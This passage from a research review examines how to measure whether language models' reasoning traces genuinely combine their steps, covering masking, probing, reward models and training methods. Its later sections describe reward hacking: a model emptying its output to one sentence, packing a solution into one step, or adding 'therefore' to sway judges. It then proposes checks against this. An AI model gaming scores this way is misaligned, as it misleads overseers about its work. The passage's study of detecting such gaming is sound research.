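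The text may misstate the computation. The model could write "using the net gain from before" while drawing mostly on the last few sentences, or on a result it worked out internally. If so, even a perfect dependency graph would describe only the written argument.

Masking may instead be too noisy to test the written connections, particularly over long distances. Lee and colleagues cite work on artificial logic problems and on retrieval from long texts, in which distance alone added noise to how models represented dependencies. They still conclude that the measured dependencies do not match the written ones.

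The noise explanation currently has more support. Masking agreed only weakly with resampling, another measure of causal influence, so its failure to agree with the text is weak evidence against the text. Besides the use of a result, masking counts influences that no arrow should show, such as the previous sentence's effect on a calculation's wording, notation and pronouns. It also gives a low score to a distant result that the model has since restated, even if the text cites that result. Some of the arrows are wrong too, because a language model drew them.

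None of this shows that the text is accurate. Two further tests would help decide between the readings. The first would compare only pairs of steps that are equally far apart. If pairs with an arrow still had no higher scores than pairs without one, distance could not be the explanation. The second would use problems in which a late step needs a number that the model cannot guess and that appears only once, far back in the trace. Masking that number should have a large effect, and if it doesn't, the measure is faulty.

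### Reading a graph from the activations

A different approach looks for the dependency graph inside the model. Zhong, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *From Chains to DAGs*, used ProofWriter, a set of simple logic problems with proofs that each provide a correct dependency graph. In one problem, Fiona is cold, cold people are green, and a chain of further rules leads to the conclusion that Fiona is nice.

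The researchers gave a model the facts and rules, then one statement from the proof, and recorded the model's activations for that statement. They trained linear probes on these activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it can find only information that is available in a simple form. One probe predicted a statement's depth, or how far along the proof it comes, and another predicted the distance between two statements. A program then drew arrows between statements predicted to be close together, pointing from the shallower to the deeper.

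The probes worked best in the middle layers. In one example with Qwen3-14B, the predicted arrows were almost random at the first layer. By layer 22, the method had recovered five of the six correct arrows with few false ones, and it slowly got worse in later layers. Larger models gave better results.

Simple cues in the text do not explain this. The probes did much worse when the researchers gave the model a statement without the facts and rules, replaced the activations with word counts, or shuffled the correct depths and distances. Qwen3-14B's activations therefore contain information about how the statements of a proof connect.

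A probe could, however, get most of the graph right using only the order of the statements. In the test set, 90% of the pairs one level apart in depth had an arrow between them, and these pairs accounted for 82% of all the arrows at gaps of one to five levels. The nearest-step rule did well against masking for a similar reason.

The result is also consistent with the poor match Lee and colleagues found. The probes recover the graph of a proof supplied with the problem, whereas Lee and colleagues studied arrows in text a model wrote for itself. A model could represent the correct proof well and then write a trace that follows another route.

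A model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. For example, a probe might detect that 240 is even, although nothing in the tank problem depends on that. Similarly, a probe might find in the activations for the listed trace that the 16 could follow from the 20, 30 and 48, even if the model recalled the 16. Zhong and colleagues say that their probes measure whether information is accessible, not whether the model needs it. The graph was easier to recover in problems that the model went on to solve, but the scores for solved and unsolved problems overlapped heavily.

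A later version of the study came closer to testing whether the model uses the connections. While Qwen3-4B was solving a problem, the researchers shifted its activations to make the probes' output more like the correct graph, then let it continue. This can test whether the directions found by the probes affect the answer. But the researchers used the correct graph to calculate the shift, so any improvement could come partly from information in that graph. An experiment on the model's own connections would instead erase the link between two steps, such as the 20 and the 15, and check whether the 15 changes while unrelated steps stay the same.

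## What the scores predict and what happens when models are trained on them

An integration score is more useful if it predicts something beyond the trace, such as whether a model can solve problems that require combining facts. Researchers can also use scores to choose among traces or to train models, but a model trained on the scores may learn to raise them without reasoning any better.

### Tasks that a list cannot solve

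Models can know every part of an answer and still get the answer wrong. Press, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*:

compositionality gap = questions with every sub-question right but the whole wrong ÷ questions with every sub-question right

A model adds to the gap if it gives the right birth years for Norman Jewison and Nicole Holofcener but names the wrong one as older. For GPT-3 models, the gap was about 40% and did not shrink as the models grew. Those models are obsolete, but the definition still helps distinguish failing to combine facts from not knowing them.

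*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) presents tasks that can vary in relational complexity, which it defines as the smallest number of independent items a solver must consider together to carry out a reasoning step. Some tasks are grids of numbers with one value missing. If each number is the previous one plus a fixed amount, the complexity is 2. If the last number in each row depends on the sum of all the others, the complexity grows with the length of the row.

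Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT 5.2 were almost perfect on the first kind of grid, with about 91% accuracy even at 30 × 30. On 9 × 9 grids of the second kind, only GPT 5.2 beat the 12.5% expected from guessing, scoring 21%. Having more items to read did not by itself cause failure. The models also had to say whether all the molecules in a set shared one chemical formula, a task whose complexity stays at 2 however many molecules there are. Their accuracy rose from 56% with 5 molecules to 71% with 50.

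Some of the drops in the study are not clearly failures to combine. Once a model knows the row-sum rule, it can keep a running total and add one number at a time. The paper assigns the molecule task a complexity of 2 for much the same reason, so the hard part of the grid may be discovering the rule. In a biology task, average accuracy fell from 35% to 1% as the number of species groups to identify rose from 4 to 25, but an answer counted only if it named exactly the right groups. A model with an independent 95% chance of identifying each group would get all 4 right 81% of the time and all 25 only 28% of the time.

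REL scores only answers, but researchers could use its tasks to test a trace score. They could sample many traces for each problem, hide the final answers and assign each trace an integration level. They could then compare traces for the same problem in which all the separate results are correct. If traces at level 4 lead to the right answer more often than equally long ones at level 2, the level helps predict the final answer's correctness beyond what step correctness predicts.

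The advantage should also grow with relational complexity and disappear at a complexity of 1, where there is nothing to combine. If it is just as large at 1, the score probably reflects general quality. Stronger models have come out since the study, so the test might need harder problems, which REL's generators can produce.

### Choosing and rewarding better traces

Zhang and colleagues used their dependency graphs to train a Thinking Reward Model, which scores the quality of a trace. They built it in five steps:

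1. Open-weight models answered 64,000 maths and science questions, and the researchers kept only traces with verified correct answers.
2. DeepSeek-V3.2 turned the traces into graphs.
3. DeepSeek-V3.2 compared pairs of traces for the same question. To judge overall structure, it read a summary of each node, with labels for branches and merges. To judge single steps, it read the text of those leading to the answer. It considered effectiveness and efficiency at both levels, then picked a winner.
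4. It made each comparison three times in each order. The researchers kept 103,000 pairs with a consistent winner for training.
5. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned to give the winner a higher score from the text alone, without a graph.

The last step uses a standard formula for the probability that trace a beats trace b:

P(a beats b) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of b − score of a))

The pairs include only traces with correct answers. Otherwise, the judge could prefer a trace for its answer, and the reward model would partly learn to predict correctness. The two tank traces would make a suitable pair because both end on 16, so a judge that prefers one must have another reason.

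However, that reason may not be integration. Two of the four criteria concern efficiency, so a trace can be preferred because it is shorter. The labels seem to match human preferences. On 400 sampled pairs, human experts agreed with 90.0% of the labels, excluding ties.

The reward model's training data contained no wrong answers, yet the traces it scored higher were more often correct. Qwen3-8B solved 44.7% of the AIME 2024 competition problems with one trace per problem, and 64.0% when it generated 16 traces and the reward model chose one. This gain of 19.3 percentage points was the largest in the study.

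Larger models gained less. On AIME 2025, choosing from 16 traces raised GPT-OSS-120B from 80.0% to 86.7% and Qwen3-235B from 71.3% to 78.7%. The best rival reward models reached 84.7% and 76.7%. AIME 2025 has 30 problems and the researchers repeated each test five times, so each lead over the best rival is three correct answers out of 150.

These results are good evidence that a score for reasoning quality can predict correctness, but they don't show which part of the score is responsible. Feng and colleagues found that traces with a smaller share of abandoned steps were more often right, so a reward model that gives higher scores to efficient traces could predict correctness partly for that reason. Picking the shortest of the 16 traces would be a useful comparison.

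Zhang and colleagues also used the score in reinforcement learning, where a model writes many responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Their reward was

reward = correct × (0.8 + 0.2 × s)

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and s is the reward model's score, converted to a number between 0 and 1. A wrong answer earns nothing however good its trace looks. The table compares this with a reward for correct answers alone and with a bonus from ReasonFlux, a reward model that mainly judges single steps. The figures are average accuracy on five sets of science and general reasoning questions and five sets of maths questions.

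| Model | Questions | Answer only | With ReasonFlux | With Thinking Reward Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science and general | 17.3% | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| | Maths | 32.5% | 33.3% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Science and general | 27.9% | 30.1% | 31.1% |
| | Maths | 44.0% | 44.5% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Science and general | 27.9% | 29.8% | 31.8% |
| | Maths | 20.4% | 23.2% | 24.2% |

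The largest gain over the answer-only reward is 3.9 points, for Llama on science and general questions. The gain over ReasonFlux is between 1.0 and 2.4 points.

Raising the bonus's weight from 0.2 to 0.8 did not help. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 28.1% and 43.8%, about the same as with no bonus. The researchers argue that the bonus leaves the set of best possible policies unchanged, but the formula can give a less accurate model a higher reward if its traces score better. At a weight of 0.2, a model that is right 90% of the time with perfect trace scores earns 0.90 on average, while one that is always right with the lowest scores earns 0.80. At 0.8, the second model would earn 0.20.

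DeepSeek-V3.2 also preferred the traces of models trained with the bonus. But it had labelled the pairs used to train the reward model, so this result can't show whether the trained models reason better or have learned to produce traces it prefers.

### Training each link separately

Chu and colleagues measured how often sound steps fail to support an answer, and also developed a training method, E-Closure, to reduce these failures. It makes small changes to the evidence or the question and trains the model to change its reasoning trace and answer to match. One of their examples asks in which country a work's author was born.

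| Version | What changes | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | Ada wrote it. Ada was born in Paris, France. The requested country is France. | France |
| Evidence edit | A passage now gives Ada's birthplace as Berlin | Ada wrote it. Ada was born in Berlin, Germany. The requested country is Germany. | Germany |
| Question edit | The question now asks for the city | Ada wrote it. Ada was born in Paris, France. The requested city is Paris. | Paris |

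The model learns to write all three responses. It also learns three preferences, each in both directions:

- **Evidence to step:** after "Ada wrote it", the Paris step should be more likely with the original passage and the Berlin step with the edited one.
- **Question to trace:** the trace that ends in a country should be more likely when the question asks for a country, and the one that ends in a city when it asks for a city.
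- **Trace to answer:** with the original question and evidence in both cases, "France" should be more likely after the Paris trace and "Germany" after the Berlin trace.

For each preference, training tries to raise a margin to at least 0.5:

margin = average log-probability of the matching text − average log-probability of the other text

The average is over tokens, so a longer text is not at a disadvantage. Using both directions prevents a model from succeeding by always preferring "France".

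Chu and colleagues trained three models on 2,566 sets of examples like this one and tested them on the 866 questions from their earlier study. The table averages the results over nine combinations of model and question set. A response with sound steps counts as reliable if it is also globally sufficient and as a gap case if it isn't.

| Training | Correct | Every step sound | Globally sufficient | Reliable | Gap cases |
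|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 75.5% | 86.8% | 70.0% | 5.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.8% | 92.6% | 85.5% | 81.9% | 10.7% |
| Fine-tuning that includes the edited examples | 88.7% | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 10.4% |
| Preferences between whole responses | 90.5% | 92.9% | 84.9% | 81.2% | 11.6% |
| E-Closure | 92.8% | 95.2% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 6.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved answers and steps but slightly lowered global sufficiency. Only E-Closure improved all three. Models trained with E-Closure produced more gap cases than the untrained models, partly because a response with an unsound step can't be a gap case and the untrained models wrote many such responses. Among responses with sound steps, gap cases made up about 7.2% without training, 11.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 6.5% after E-Closure. On MuSiQue, the hardest question set, 12% to 19% of all responses were still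 gap cases after E-Closure.

GPT-5.6 Sol built the training examples and also graded the results, so the models may have learned features that this grader happens to score highly. People also checked responses to 90 of the questions.

E-Closure also made answers depend more on the written trace. On held-out examples, the preferred answer changed with the trace in every pair, compared with about 30% of pairs for models trained on preferences between whole responses. A model that follows its trace this closely will also follow the trace's mistakes. The result is relevant to whether a model uses what it writes, but the last sentence of the Berlin trace already names Germany, so the model may only be copying it.

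The method doesn't directly reward connecting the steps either. Its original example traces state the connections, but the grading uses the earlier study's rules, so a trace that only lists correct steps can still pass.

### Writing "therefore" without connecting anything

A model rewarded for integration could learn to write "combining these results" without combining them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as

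score = true quality + bias + noise

and defines reward hacking as growth in the bias during training. If linking words sway a judge, for example, a model can earn more by adding them.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, using only scores from process reward models as the reward. With a Skywork reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. With a Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no error, so a scorer designed to detect the first wrong step does not penalise it.

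To find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style, the researchers rephrased the trained model's traces without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after it and 0.472 after rephrasing, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain. Given the low accuracy, the remaining 57% probably didn't reflect sound reasoning either. In a separate test, words such as "Therefore" and "Thus" helped raise the Skywork model's scores for flawed traces.

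The model was small and the problems were far too hard for it, so it had few good solutions to learn from. A more capable model might improve its reasoning for longer before learning such shortcuts. Also, neither reward depended on whether the answer was correct, unlike the one Zhang and colleagues used.

Models can also exploit the way a scorer divides a trace. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), training on step scores led to empty or nonsensical responses. With a reward model trained on different labels, Qwen2.5-7B instead put its whole solution into one long step. Some graph measures would also reward this, because a graph with a single node has no unused steps and a support share of 1, whatever text the node contains.

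Rubrics have similar problems. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, and a judge decided which rubric items each answer met. Three stronger judges from different companies checked those decisions but had no effect on training. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of newly credited medical items that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

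In 34.6% of the cases it wrongly credited, the training judge accepted something the answer only implied or left out. A judge scoring integration makes the same mistake when it adds the three fractions itself and gives credit for the addition to the tank trace that only lists them.

A better judge solved only part of the problem. When GPT-OSS-120B was the judge during training, the three outside judges preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this is because 90.2% of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of content. The question "Does the trace state how all the points combine?" is also about presence, so a model could satisfy it by adding a sentence.

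### Checks during training

None of these studies trained a model on an integration level, so nobody knows how quickly a model would learn to game one. Their methods suggest several checks, though.

One check is to have a held-out judge, which plays no part in training, score the same responses as the training judge. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, did this every 20 training steps. On new medical questions, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while the held-out judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. Judges often differ in strictness, and a fixed difference could explain a gap between their scores, but not why one rose while the other fell.

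Held-out judges can all miss the same flaws, particularly if they all fill in missing inferences themselves. It would help to include human judges, or a judge that must quote the sentence that combines the points.

Yang and colleagues also made the reward harder to game by dropping a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's items at each training step. For their largest model, dropping about half raised the held-out judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. This slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when no items were dropped.

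Random dropping works less well when several items measure nearly the same thing. If three items all reward connected steps and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. So the researchers also tried dropping similar items as a group, which improved results further.

Another check is to remove linking words from traces and score them again. Researchers should repeat this check during training, because a judge whose scores don't depend on style in ordinary traces may still be swayed by it once a model has learned which style raises its scores. In the study by Tiwari and colleagues, rephrasing ordinary traces usually changed a larger Skywork model's scores by less than 0.1, but rephrasing the trained model's traces lowered their average score from the smaller Skywork model by 0.169.

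Researchers can also repeat two of the earlier tests during training. The first tests the judge by deleting the sentence that combines the results, and the second tests the model by changing a number in that sentence. If integration levels rise but the model's answers follow the changed numbers less often, the model may be writing connections that it doesn't use.

Tasks like those in REL provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the trace. A model should get more of the high-complexity problems right if it has learned to combine more results, but not if it has only learned to write words like "therefore".
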